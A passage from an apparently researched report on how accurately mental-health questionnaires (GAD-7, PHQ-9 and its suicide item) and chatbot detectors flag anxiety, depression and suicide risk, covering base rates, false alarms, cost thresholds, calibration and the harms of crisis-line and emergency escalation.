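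How long people have been anxious also affects how the GAD-7 performs. The questionnaire covers the past two weeks, but a diagnosis of generalised anxiety disorder requires six months of symptoms. Spitzer and colleagues found that a third of the patients who scored 10 or more had been anxious for less than six months, so they could not qualify for the diagnosis. Any group with many recent worries will produce more of these false alarms. This may partly explain why 37% of students without the disorder screened positive in one study in the Cochrane review, compared with 2% in a study of the general population.

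Sensitivity is calculated only among people with the condition and specificity only among people without it, so the base rate alone cannot change either figure. But Aktürk and colleagues found higher sensitivity in studies with a higher base rate. This may be because places with more cases also have more severe ones. It may also be because interviewers everywhere wrongly diagnose a few low scorers, and these people make up a larger share of diagnosed cases when true cases are rare.

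### People who are already looking for help

Mental-health chatbots attract people who feel unwell, and the main evidence on both questionnaires leaves such people out. Aktürk and colleagues excluded studies of people seeking help in mental-health settings or recruited because of their symptoms. Negeri and colleagues did the same in their PHQ-9 meta-analysis. This exclusion suits a study of screening, but it means neither review estimates accuracy for a typical user of a mental-health chatbot.

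Smaller studies have tested the GAD-7 on psychiatric patients. Simpson, Glazer and colleagues (2014), in *Comparative Efficacy of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder 7-Item Scale*, reviewed the records of 240 pregnant women and new mothers at a Canadian clinic, most of them referred by family doctors, obstetricians or midwives. Johnson, Ulvenes and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties of the General Anxiety Disorder 7-Item (GAD-7) Scale*, cite results from 1,082 psychiatric patients with a range of diagnoses. The table compares both groups with the averages in the Cochrane review.

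| Group | Sensitivity at about 10 | Specificity at about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People outside healthcare (5 studies) | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| General patients (7 studies) | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Patients with a specific condition, such as epilepsy or cancer (23 studies) | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Perinatal women referred to psychiatry | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Mixed psychiatric patients | 0.74 | 0.54 |

The differences between the first three rows could be due to chance. The drop in specificity in the last two rows is much larger and is what a spectrum effect would produce. Only 31 of the 240 women in Simpson and colleagues' study had no psychiatric disorder, and major depression was the most common main diagnosis. Depressed people are often restless, irritable and worried, so about half of the women without generalised anxiety disorder scored 10 or more.

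Simpson and colleagues found that a cut-off of 13 worked best, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 73%. The GAD-7's best cut-off therefore ranges from 7 in the Cochrane review to 13 in this clinic. Their figure has weaknesses, since they chose it after seeing the data and relied on psychiatrists' ordinary diagnoses instead of a standardised interview. Changing the cut-off may also not solve the problem. According to Johnson and colleagues, no cut-off gave an acceptable balance of sensitivity and specificity in Rutter's *Psychometric properties of the GAD-7 in outpatients with anxiety and mood disorders*, a study of 536 patients at a specialist clinic.

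One study goes against this pattern. *Screening for generalized anxiety* tested a computerised GAD-7 in Spanish primary care and reported a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.78 at a cut-off of 10, close to the original results. It also reported a positive predictive value of 0.93, which is possible only if about 77% of the patients had the disorder, so they can't have been typical primary care patients. A high base rate evidently doesn't always lower specificity much. It matters more whether the patients without the disorder are well or have something that resembles anxiety.

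Some of these false alarms may still identify people who need care, such as a depressed woman who screens positive for anxiety. A chatbot's cut-off may therefore be better at finding people who should see a clinician than its specificity for one disorder implies. The developer would have to measure this directly, using a reference standard that records whether each person needed care.

Johnson and colleagues also tested the GAD-7 themselves, on patients at Norwegian psychiatric units. Their best cut-off was 8, with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.70, which looks far better than the other psychiatric results. But they compared the GAD-7 with another anxiety questionnaire, the Beck Anxiety Inventory, rather than with interviews. A person's scores on two questionnaires about similar symptoms tend to agree, even when both are wrong about the diagnosis. A severity predictor whose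 developer has checked it only against PHQ-9 scores may look more accurate than it is for the same reason.

### Counting high scores

A company that reports the share of its users scoring 10 or above on the PHQ-9 as the share who are depressed will probably overstate depression. Researchers often report scores this way too. *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 scores do not accurately estimate depression prevalence* (2020) compared the two figures in 44 studies with 9,242 participants, all of whom had a SCID interview. On average, 24.6% of participants scored 10 or more, but only 12.1% had major depression. Within individual studies, the first figure averaged 2.5 times the second.

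The accuracy figures for the PHQ-9 predict almost exactly this result. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85 and a base rate of 12.1%, the questionnaire correctly flags 10.3% of the group and wrongly flags another 13.2%, for a total of 23.5%. This total is higher than the base rate because false alarms outnumber missed cases.

A higher cut-off can bring the number of people who screen positive closer to the number who have the disorder without identifying the right people. In the original GAD-7 study, 9% of patients scored 15 or more, and 8% had generalised anxiety disorder. But a cut-off of 15 missed half of the people with the disorder, and false positives offset the missed cases. For the PHQ-9, a cut-off of 14 came closest to the true rate of depression on average, yet individual studies were still off by an average of 4.8 percentage points. The error in a new study could plausibly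 be as large as 14 percentage points in either direction, so no standard correction would work for a new study or for a chatbot's users.

### What a developer can borrow

If a chatbot asks the GAD-7 or PHQ-9 questions word for word, 10 is a reasonable starting cut-off. Levis and colleagues advise using cut-offs from well-conducted meta-analyses unless a large study, or several studies that agree, supports a different one. A developer with a few hundred interviewed users should therefore not replace 10 with whichever cut-off performed best among them.

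A cut-off's sensitivity and specificity in a new population can differ from the published figures. For users who resemble psychiatric patients, a developer should plan for a specificity closer to the 52% in Simpson and colleagues' clinic than to the 91% in the Cochrane review, until someone has interviewed a sample of the chatbot's users.

Published cut-offs apply even less well to a severity predictor. The GAD-7's scores seem to have shifted by about three points between the original clinics and the later studies, although its seven questions changed only in translation. A predictor has no fixed questions, so an estimate of 10 from a conversation may not correspond to a questionnaire score of 10. The predictor needs its own table of sensitivity and specificity, built from interviews with people who use the product.

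Aktürk and colleagues doubt that a fixed cut-off is an efficient way to screen unselected groups for anxiety. They suggest that clinicians interpret the score alongside everything else they know about the person. A very low score with no other warning signs would need no action, and a high score would lead straight to an assessment. For a score near the cut-off, the clinician would investigate further if there were other warning signs, and otherwise repeat the questionnaire later. Nobody has yet tested this approach with the GAD-7, but a chatbot could adopt a version of it fairly easily because it can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation.

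## From accuracy to a decision: base rates, false alarms and costs

When a chatbot flags a user, the developer has to estimate how likely that user is to need help. This probability depends on the flagging system's sensitivity and specificity, and on how common the problem is among the chatbot's users. Whether the probability is high enough to justify bringing in a human depends on how much harm a missed case or a false alarm would do.

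### Bayes' rule for a positive screen

People who screen positive are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms. Correct detections make up a share of the whole group equal to sensitivity times the base rate. False alarms make up a share equal to one minus specificity, times the share of people without the condition. Bayes' rule gives the positive predictive value by dividing the correct detections by all the positives:

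Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The PHQ-9's pooled sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, and the base rate among all participants in the meta-analysis by Negeri and colleagues is about 10%. With these values, the formula gives 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.135), or 39%. The table shows how the results for 10,000 people change when only the base rate changes.

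| Base rate | Correctly flagged | Missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 425 | 75 | 1,425 | 23% |
| 10% | 850 | 150 | 1,350 | 39% |
| 25% | 2,125 | 375 | 1,125 | 65% |

The same rule is easier to apply with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a person has the condition by sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7. At a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a positive result raises them to about 5.7 to 9. The multiplier is the same in every group, so a group with very low starting odds still has low odds after a positive result.

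### The same accuracy in a general chatbot

Users of a general chatbot are such a group. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector for these users had the PHQ-9's sensitivity and specificity, both 0.85. Out of a million weekly users, 1,500 would have such conversations. The detector would find 1,275 of them and miss 225. It would also raise about 150,000 false alarms, so about one alarm in 118 would be correct.

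An alarm still raises the probability from 1 in 667 to 1 in 118. But a company could hardly have staff review every case. At ten minutes per alarm, this would take about 25,000 hours a week for every million users, or about 630 full-time staff.

For half of all alarms to be correct at the same sensitivity, only 1,275 of the 998,500 other users could trigger false alarms, which requires a specificity of about 99.87%. Eleven reviewers could then handle the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users. At that scale, a specificity of 85% would mean 120 million false alarms a week, and even 99.87% would mean about a million.

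A chatbot built for mental health would probably have a higher base rate, so it could use a less specific detector. If 5% of its users were at risk, a specificity of 95.5% would be enough for half of the alarms to be correct. A developer who moves a detector from one product to another therefore has to recalculate its predictive value, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

The 0.15% figure is uncertain because it depends on a detector. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially, and says its system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. The company did not publish the detector's sensitivity or specificity with the estimate, and small errors would change the result a lot. If a detector with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 99.9% flagged 0.15% of users, the true rate would be only 0.06%, and most of the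 flagged users would be false alarms. If the detector raised no false alarms but found only half of the cases, the true rate would be 0.3%.

### When a chatbot scores every message

A patient usually fills in the PHQ-9 once per visit. A chatbot may score every message, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a detector has a specificity of 99% per message and its errors are independent. Over 50 messages, 39% of users who are not at risk would get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50). Lowering that figure to 1% would require a specificity of about 99.98% per message.

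In practice, the errors are not independent, because the same person writes the messages and the same model reads them, often with the earlier conversation as context. A user who is writing a crime novel or has a dark sense of humour may set off the detector repeatedly, while someone asking for recipes never does. If the detector made the same mistake on all of a user's messages or on none of them, the chance of a false alarm over 50 messages would still be 1%. The real figure is probably between 1% and 39%.

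Suppose, for example, that 10% of users write in a way that triggers a false alarm on one message in ten, and the rest never trigger one. The average specificity is again 99% per message. After 50 messages, about 10% of users have had a false alarm, which is far better than 39%. But those users have had an average of five each, so a chatbot that contacted someone after every alarm would do so repeatedly for the same users.

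Missed cases cluster for the same reason. A user who hints at suicide only indirectly may do so in every message, so scoring 50 messages does not provide 50 independent chances to detect the risk.

A developer therefore needs to specify whether a false-alarm rate applies to messages, conversations or weeks of use. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a third of its figure for weekly users, which counts only explicit signs. Even with a specificity of 99.87% per week, about 6% of users who were never at risk would have at least one false alarm in a year, assuming independent errors.

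### Whether most alarms have to be correct

Psychiatrists have long argued about whether a prediction that is usually wrong can be useful. In *Pokorny's complaint*, Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017) describe a 1983 study by Alex Pokorny in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions of suicide were false positives and more than half of the suicides occurred among patients classed as low risk. Nielssen and colleagues say later prospective studies found much the same, and conclude that mental health services should aim to give all patients an adequate standard of care instead of selecting some by predicted risk. According to *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals*, revised guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using suicide risk assessments to predict suicide.

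Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, reply that a low predictive value does not by itself rule out using a tool. Many false alarms may be acceptable if being flagged does a person no harm and the help offered has other benefits. Fazel helped develop one of the tools the critics attack, but the argument does not depend on that tool. It also explains part of the disagreement, since a prediction too weak to justify detaining someone may be good enough to justify a phone call.

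### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

The cost rule makes this argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that a user is at risk. If the chatbot acts, the user is not at risk with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If it does nothing, the expected cost is *p* × C(miss). Acting is better when the second amount is larger, which means when

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

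If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If it is 999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) works through an example with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is cancerous. It rates the harm of missing a cancer at 95, based on the percentage of patients who would die or suffer severe illness, and the harm of unnecessary surgery at 5. Some patients die or become severely ill even when doctors find the cancer, so it rates the harm in detected cases at 15. Detection therefore reduces harm by 80, and the risk threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. At that threshold, the model finds 98% of cancers with a specificity of 61%. At 31%, the threshold with the fewest total errors, it would find only 88%.

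C(miss) in the rule is therefore only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a chatbot's showing a crisis number prevents death in only a small fraction of cases, C(miss) for that action is the same small fraction of the harm of death. A less effective action needs a higher threshold, even when its false alarms do the same harm.

A clinic can apply the same reasoning to a questionnaire by adding up the false alarms and misses at each cut-off, weighted by how serious each error is. The table shows these totals for 1,000 people at a base rate of 10%, using the pooled PHQ-9 figures from Negeri and colleagues. Each false alarm counts as 1 and each miss as 3, 9 or 20. The lowest total in each column is in bold.

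| Cut-off | Missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 3 | Total if a miss costs 9 | Total if a miss costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 234 | 258 | 306 | **394** |
| 9 | 11 | 180 | 213 | 279 | 400 |
| 10 | 15 | 135 | 180 | **270** | 435 |
| 11 | 19 | 108 | **165** | 279 | 488 |
| 12 | 25 | 90 | **165** | 315 | 590 |
| 15 | 48 | 36 | 180 | 468 | 996 |

The questionnaire and the people are the same in every column, yet the best cut-off ranges from 8 to 12.

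### The price hidden in Youden's J

The cut-off of 10 also has the highest Youden's J, and it has the lowest weighted total of errors above when one miss counts as much as nine false alarms. The two results agree because J gives errors the same weights when the base rate is 10%. In a group of 1,000 people, finding one more of the 100 cases then raises sensitivity by one percentage point, and nine more false alarms among the other 900 people lower specificity by one point. J adds sensitivity and specificity, so one more case found offsets nine more false alarms.

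In general, maximising J treats one miss as being as bad as (1 − base rate) / base rate false alarms. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, express the same result as a probability. The cut-off with the highest J is the one a person would choose if their threshold probability equalled the base rate.

Maximising J means counting one miss as heavily as three false alarms when the base rate is 25%, and as heavily as about 666 when it is 0.15%. The ratio changes only because J uses the percentage of errors among at-risk users and among other users, and these groups differ in size, not because a miss is worse where fewer people are at risk. A developer who maximises J on a test set with equal numbers of at-risk and other users may think that the two errors count equally, but in a general chatbot the same threshold implies a ratio of about 666 to 1. That might be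 reasonable if the chatbot responds by showing a phone number, but it would be hard to defend if it calls the police.

### Decision curves

Developers rarely know the exact ratio of costs, but they can compare options over a range of plausible ones. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis for this purpose in 2006. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the formula:

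Net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *w*

Here *w* is the threshold probability expressed as odds, so a threshold of 10% gives a *w* of 1/9. Net benefit is measured in correct detections. For the PHQ-9 at a cut-off of 10 and a base rate of 10%, it is 0.085 − 0.135 / 9, or 0.07. This is equivalent to finding 7 people with depression in every 100 tested, with no false alarms. A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability and compares it with the net benefit of acting on everyone or on no one.

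Including those two alternatives matters because a fairly accurate test can be worse than either. At a threshold of 1%, the PHQ-9 has a net benefit of 0.084, compared with 0.091 for interviewing everyone. A clinic that considered a miss 99 times as bad as an unnecessary interview should therefore skip the questionnaire and interview everyone, if it had the staff.

The hypothetical chatbot detector, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, helps only if finding one at-risk user is worth between about 117 and 3,770 false alarms. It raises about 117 false alarms for each at-risk user it finds, so a developer who would accept fewer than that should ignore it. Among the users it does not flag, about 3,770 are not at risk for every one who is. A developer who would accept more false alarms than that to find one at-risk user should act for everyone, for example by keeping a crisis number permanently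 on screen.

### Calibration

The cost rule works only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If a model is calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the users it gives a 10% probability, for example, are at risk. The AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on ranking. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing all of a cancer model's estimates by ten. The ranking and the AUC would not change, but a patient with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and might decline a biopsy.

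Seyedsalehi and Fazel write that research on suicide prediction has "almost entirely overlooked" calibration. Calibration matters to chatbot developers partly because a severity predictor's output, such as an estimated PHQ-9 score of 14, is not a probability. Someone has to work out how many users with that estimate are at risk.

A change in base rate also makes a model's probability estimates poorly calibrated. Suppose a developer trains a model on equal numbers of at-risk and other conversations, then uses it where 0.15% of users are at risk. An estimate of 90% in training means odds of 9 to 1, but in the new population the correct odds are about 9 to 666, or a probability of 1.3%. This correction assumes that both at-risk users and other users write the same way in the two populations. If they don't, the developer needs new data. Checking very low probabilities takes a lot of data, since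 a group of 10,000 users with an estimated risk of 0.1% should contain only ten cases.

### What is known about the costs

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, calculated how accurate a suicide prediction has to be to justify its cost. They simulated American primary care patients, who attempt suicide at a rate of about 175 per 100,000 a year. Each flagged patient had a $76 in-person assessment, followed by either a series of follow-up phone calls or cognitive behavioural therapy. The calls cost $96 and reduced suicide attempts by 17%, while the therapy cost $1,088 and reduced them by 53%. Ross and colleagues counted an intervention as cost-effective if it cost the health system no more than $150,000 for each year of healthy life gained.

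| | Follow-up calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity needed at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| Positive predictive value needed for a suicide attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |

These requirements are low. Prediction models based on health records already had sensitivities of 26% to 48% at that specificity, which was accurate enough for the calls and, in some cases, for therapy. They also depend on how much a society will pay. At a limit of $50,000 per year of healthy life, the calls would need a sensitivity of 57%.

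The hypothetical chatbot detector also has a predictive value of 0.8%, but this does not show that it meets the requirement for phone calls, because it predicts signs of suicidal planning in a conversation, while the study's figure refers to suicide attempts. Most of the evidence that the interventions work also comes from people who had sought emergency care, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues had no data on harms such as stigma among primary care patients, so their simulation treats a false alarm mainly as wasted money and time. That is reasonable for a friendly phone call, but much less so for a police visit.

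#### Crisis lines

Showing a crisis number costs the chatbot's developer little, but someone has to answer the calls. According to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), the American 988 line received 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier, and nearly 50% more than two years earlier. Since its launch in July 2022, it had received over 23 million contacts, or roughly 120,000 a week. If a chatbot wrongly showed a crisis number to 120 million people a week, as in the ChatGPT example, and one in a thousand made contact, that would add another 120,000 contacts a week, although spread across crisis lines around the world.

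The 988 crisis line has coped fairly well with growth so far. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that the federal audit office found steady answer rates for calls and texts in the 2025 fiscal year. But average response times for texts and chats varied widely, and chatbot users may well prefer writing to calling. Wynants and colleagues note that false positives do more harm where waiting lists are long, because they delay treatment for people who need it. The same would apply to a crowded crisis line.

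Showing users the 988 number may have considerable benefits. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents’ Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) describes a study in which suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% below projections after 988's launch, and 18% below in the states that used it most. The comparison can't show that the crisis line caused the difference. But users who don't need the number can ignore it, so a modest benefit would justify showing it even when the probability of risk is low.

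#### Police and hospitals

Emergency intervention has far more serious drawbacks, so crisis lines treat it as a last resort. 988 Lifeline advises counsellors to contact emergency services only if harm is imminent or under way and they cannot agree on a less invasive plan with the person. It says they do so on fewer than 2% of calls. CBS News' *Will 988 call the police?* cites data from the line's administrator, Vibrant Emotional Health, suggesting that about 1% of callers are sent emergency help against their will. According to Vibrant's *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024), local centres record these cases differently, so the true rate is uncertain.

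In a small survey described by the advocacy outlet Mad in America, 20 of 43 respondents named police intervention or violence as a risk of calling a hotline. Respondents also mentioned job loss, expulsion from school and forced commitment to a psychiatric hospital. The survey is too small, and its respondents probably too unusual, to show how common these harms are, but it does show that a false alarm can cause harm well beyond a wasted visit. Fear of these harms could also lead other users to hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot, which would then miss some cases it could have detected.

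The strongest evidence on hospitalisation comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where police bring people to an emergency department and a physician decides whether to hospitalise them against their will. Patients see whichever physician is available, and some physicians hospitalise more readily than others. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) uses this variation to estimate the effect of hospitalisation on patients whom some physicians would admit and others would release. Among these patients, hospitalisation raised the risk of death by suicide or overdose within three months from 1.1% to 2.1%, and the risk of a violent crime charge from 3.3% to 5.9%. It also lowered earnings and led more people to begin using homeless shelters, which may partly explain these increases.

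The findings are preliminary and come from one county. In *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, deBoer doubts the assumptions that patients are randomly assigned to physicians and that physicians affect outcomes only through the decision to hospitalise. If either assumption is wrong, the estimates could be wrong too. The results also don't cover patients whom every physician would admit.

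Still, they raise a problem that a higher threshold can't solve. The cost rule assumes that acting helps the people who are at risk. If forced hospitalisation harms some of them, no probability of risk is high enough to justify it for those patients. A second stage of evaluation may not catch false alarms either. Liberty Street Economics' *A Danger to Self and Others* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, reports that even physicians with low hospitalisation rates hospitalised 64% of the people they evaluated. Those people had already passed an earlier check, but a developer still can't assume that the emergency system will send home people who were flagged by mistake.

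### A separate threshold for each action

One threshold cannot serve every escalation step because the consequences of a false alarm differ too much between steps. The values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured these consequences for chatbot users. The middle column shows how many false alarms a developer would accept for each correct action.

| Action | Acceptable false alarms per correct action | Threshold probability |
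|---|---|---|
| Ask about suicidal thoughts | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Show a crisis line | 500 | 0.2% |
| Connect the user to a human | 50 | 2% |
| Alert a person the user has named | 10 | 9% |
| Call emergency services | 2 | 33% |

A flag from the hypothetical detector means a probability of 0.8%, which is only enough to justify asking a question or showing a phone number. The chatbot needs more evidence about that user before it takes stronger action. Lowering the detector's cut-off to find more people would reduce the probability further.

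The chatbot could ask flagged users directly about suicidal thoughts. Suppose it asked all 151,000 flagged users per million, and the question had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95% among them. About 1,080 at-risk users would still be flagged, along with 7,500 others, so the probability that a flagged user was at risk would rise to 13%. On these illustrative values, that would be enough to alert a person the user had named, but not to call emergency services. The question would also miss another 190 at-risk users who denied having such thoughts. The 13% is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the question's errors are unrelated to the detector's. A user whose jokes about death set off the detector may well joke in answer to the question too, and be wrongly flagged again.

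## Why a depression score is a poor measure of suicide danger

Developers have reason to doubt that a model that estimates depression severity can also detect suicide risk, because the highest scorers may not be the people who need crisis care. Item 9, the PHQ-9's only question about death or self-harm, contributes at most 3 of the 27 points. Someone who has such thoughts nearly every day but no other symptoms scores 3, in the band for which Kroenke and Spitzer proposed no action, while someone who has all eight other symptoms nearly every day but no such thoughts scores 24, in the severe band.

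### At risk but not depressed on the form

Few people give answers as lopsided as these, but the total PHQ-9 score misses at-risk people fairly often. In *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk*, Mournet, Smith and colleagues gave 727 adults on medical and surgical wards in four hospitals the PHQ-9 and two questionnaires that deal directly with suicide, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) and the Adult Suicidal Ideation Questionnaire. The following table is based on the published totals.

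| | At risk of suicide | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for depression on the PHQ-9 | 80 | 95 | 175 |
| Negative for depression on the PHQ-9 | 36 | 516 | 552 |
| **Total** | 116 | 611 | 727 |

The depression screen gave some information about suicide risk. Of the patients who screened positive for depression, 46% also screened positive for suicide risk, compared with 7% of those who screened negative. But the screen missed 36 of the 116 at-risk patients (31%). More than half of the patients it flagged were not at risk, so if a chatbot alerted someone about every such user, most of its alerts would be wrong.

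Item 9 missed even more of these patients, with 73 of the 116 (63%) reporting none of the thoughts it covers. Some of them may have been in no present danger, because a suicide attempt at any point in a person's life is enough for a positive screen on the ASQ. A patient who made an attempt twenty years ago and feels well today can truthfully answer "not at all" to item 9.

*Elevated rate of suicide risk in individuals with opioid use disorder* reports a similar gap among people with opioid addiction, with 12.4% of participants screening positive on item 9 and 30.6% on the ASQ. Six months later, the figures were 7.5% and 28.9%. Many of the ASQ positives may have come from past attempts, which would explain why its rate stayed steady.

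### Item 9 against the Columbia scale

Item 9 of the PHQ-9 flags too many people when compared with the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). The screening version of the C-SSRS has up to six yes-or-no questions, which start with a wish to be dead and go on to cover thoughts of killing oneself, possible methods, intent, a plan and suicidal behaviour.

Three studies have compared the PHQ-9's suicide item with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS) in psychiatric patients. Na, Yaramala and colleagues analysed data from 841 patients in the registry of the National Network of Depression Centers, a group of American clinics. Chung, Hanley and colleagues (2023), in *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item*, studied 2,677 people with mood disorders from the same network. *Comparison of Electronic Screening for Suicidal Risk With the Patient Health Questionnaire* (2015) used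 the records of 1,416 patients at a psychiatric outpatient clinic. The accuracy figures in the table were calculated with the C-SSRS as the reference standard.

| | 841 patients | 2,677 patients | 1,416 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive on item 9 | 41.1% | 31.6% | 24% |
| Positive on the C-SSRS | 13.4% | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Sensitivity of item 9 | 87.6% | 74.7% | 92% |
| Specificity of item 9 | 66.1% | 74.1% | 80% |
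| Positive predictive value of item 9 | 28.6% | 27.5% | 23% |

In each study, item 9 flagged roughly three or four times as many people as the C-SSRS, and only about a quarter of the people it flagged were also positive on the C-SSRS. In Chung and colleagues' study, item 9 produced 613 false alarms and 233 correct flags, and it missed 79 of the 312 people whom the C-SSRS identified.

Part of the gap comes from how a positive case is defined. Na and colleagues counted patients as positive only if they had suicidal thoughts with intent to act, or recent suicidal behaviour, so a patient who often thought about suicide but had neither was a false alarm. When any suicidal thoughts counted, Chung and colleagues found that item 9 did better, but Na and colleagues still found poor results. Some patients may appear in both studies, so the two studies may not be fully independent evidence.

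In the clinic with 1,416 patients, the researchers also reviewed the medical records and found that clinicians had judged only 20 patients (1.4%) to be at risk. The C-SSRS had flagged 19 of those 20, plus 66 others. Item 9 had flagged 343 patients, so at least 94% of its flags were false alarms by the clinicians' judgment, even if they included all 20. However, the records would miss any risk that nobody asked about or wrote down.

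In this clinic, item 9's published sensitivity of 92% means that it flagged 78 of the 85 patients who were positive on the C-SSRS, so the figure measures agreement with the C-SSRS and not with the clinicians. The researchers give the specificity as 81%, or 1,107 out of 1,376, but the denominator should be 1,331, which is the total of 1,416 patients minus the 85 positives. If 78 of the 343 flags were correct, the other 265 were false alarms, and the specificity is 80%, close to the published figure.

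Whether item 9 flags too many people or too few therefore depends on the reference standard. A chatbot's suicide detector might perform poorly against the ASQ, which counts past attempts, but well against a question about whether the user intends to attempt suicide tonight.

### One question with several meanings

Item 9 produces so many false alarms largely because it combines a wish to be dead and thoughts of self-harm in one question. Passive thoughts, such as hoping not to wake up, and urges to injure oneself without any wish to die score the same as active thoughts of suicide.

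*Thoughts of death and suicide reported by cancer patients* (Walker, Hansen and colleagues, 2011) examined what people meant by a positive answer to item 9. During routine screening at a British cancer centre, 463 outpatients gave a positive answer, and 330 of them had complete data from a follow-up telephone interview. Of those 330, about a third said they had no thoughts of being better off dead, another third had such thoughts but were not thinking of suicide, and the remaining third described clear thoughts of suicide. People with cancer have particular reasons to think about death, so the proportions may differ elsewhere, but Ruth's single point on item 9 could mean any of the three.

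The answer options add to the problem because they record how often a thought occurs, not how serious it is. Someone who wishes nearly every day that they were dead, but would never act on it, scores 3, while someone who has spent several days planning suicide scores 1.

Some services use item 9 only as a first step. According to *Implementation of collaborative care for depression in VA HIV clinics*, staff in the American veterans' health system ask two short depression questions and item 9, followed by the C-SSRS if the answer to item 9 is positive. In *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia*, researchers testing a digital insomnia treatment for sexual assault survivors in South Africa gave the C-SSRS to everyone who scored above zero on item 9. They excluded people who reported specific intent, or suicidal behaviour in the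 past three months, and referred them to other services.

The second step removes many false alarms, but people who answer "not at all" at the first step never reach it. By Chung and colleagues' figures, this would have excluded a quarter of the people whom the C-SSRS would have identified. A chatbot can avoid excluding them by asking about suicide whenever the conversation gives a reason to, whatever the user's depression score.

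### Who went on to attempt suicide

The PHQ-9 total compares better with direct questions about suicidal thoughts when researchers test how well each predicts later suicide attempts. Bryan, Allen and colleagues, in *Does suicide risk screening improve the identification of primary care patients*, recruited 2,744 military personnel, relatives and retirees at six military primary care clinics. The patients completed the PHQ-9 and answered questions about whether they had thought of killing themselves in the past week, in the past month or ever. Interviewers telephoned them over the following year to ask about suicide attempts.

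PHQ-9 screening identified more of the patients who attempted suicide than questions about the past week or month did. It also identified more of them than the question about lifetime suicidal thoughts did over the first three months, but fewer over six and twelve months. Bryan and colleagues concluded that asking everyone about suicide was unlikely to add much to PHQ-9 screening.

This evidence supports the depression score, but it rests on very few people. *Improving suicide risk screening to identify the highest risk patients*, a second analysis of patients from these clinics by Bryan, Allen and colleagues, reports 13 patients with suicidal behaviour in the 30 days after screening and 28 in the first 90 days. These figures include attempts that the patient abandoned or someone else interrupted. With so few cases, a handful of patients could change which question did best. The depression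 screen may also have found more of these patients simply because it flagged more people.

The second analysis also gives a reason not to treat every positive answer as an emergency. More than 95% of patients who screen positive on item 9 do not attempt or die by suicide. Bryan and colleagues identified the patients most likely to do so within a month more efficiently by adding questions from the Suicide Cognitions Scale, which covers beliefs such as being unable to bear one's pain.

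### A present state and a later act

The hospital study and the military study differ because Mournet's team compared PHQ-9 scores with current or past suicidal thoughts, while Bryan's team compared them with later suicide attempts. Depression can make a later attempt more likely in someone who has no suicidal thoughts today, so a PHQ-9 total may help predict attempts and still be poor at detecting current suicidal thoughts.

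A clinician can check a person's present state by asking, although the person may not answer truthfully. Checking a prediction requires follow-up, and help given in the meantime may change the outcome. If a chatbot flags a user who plans to attempt suicide that night, and the user accepts help and never makes an attempt, the chatbot has detected the danger correctly, but a researcher who later counts attempts would record a false alarm.

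*Does Suicidal Ideation as Measured by the PHQ-9 Predict Suicide* found that patients of the veterans' health system who answered "nearly every day" to item 9 died by suicide at 2.85 times the rate of those who answered "not at all", after adjustment for other characteristics. However, most of the suicides were among patients who had answered "not at all". And because suicide is rare, even a patient who answers "nearly every day" can still have a very low probability of dying by suicide.

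The main dispute in psychiatry about risk tools concerns prediction, which is what a chatbot does when it combines a user's age, history and mood into a probability of suicide this year. A chatbot that responds to a user who describes a plan for tonight is detecting the user's current state instead.

### The British case against risk tools

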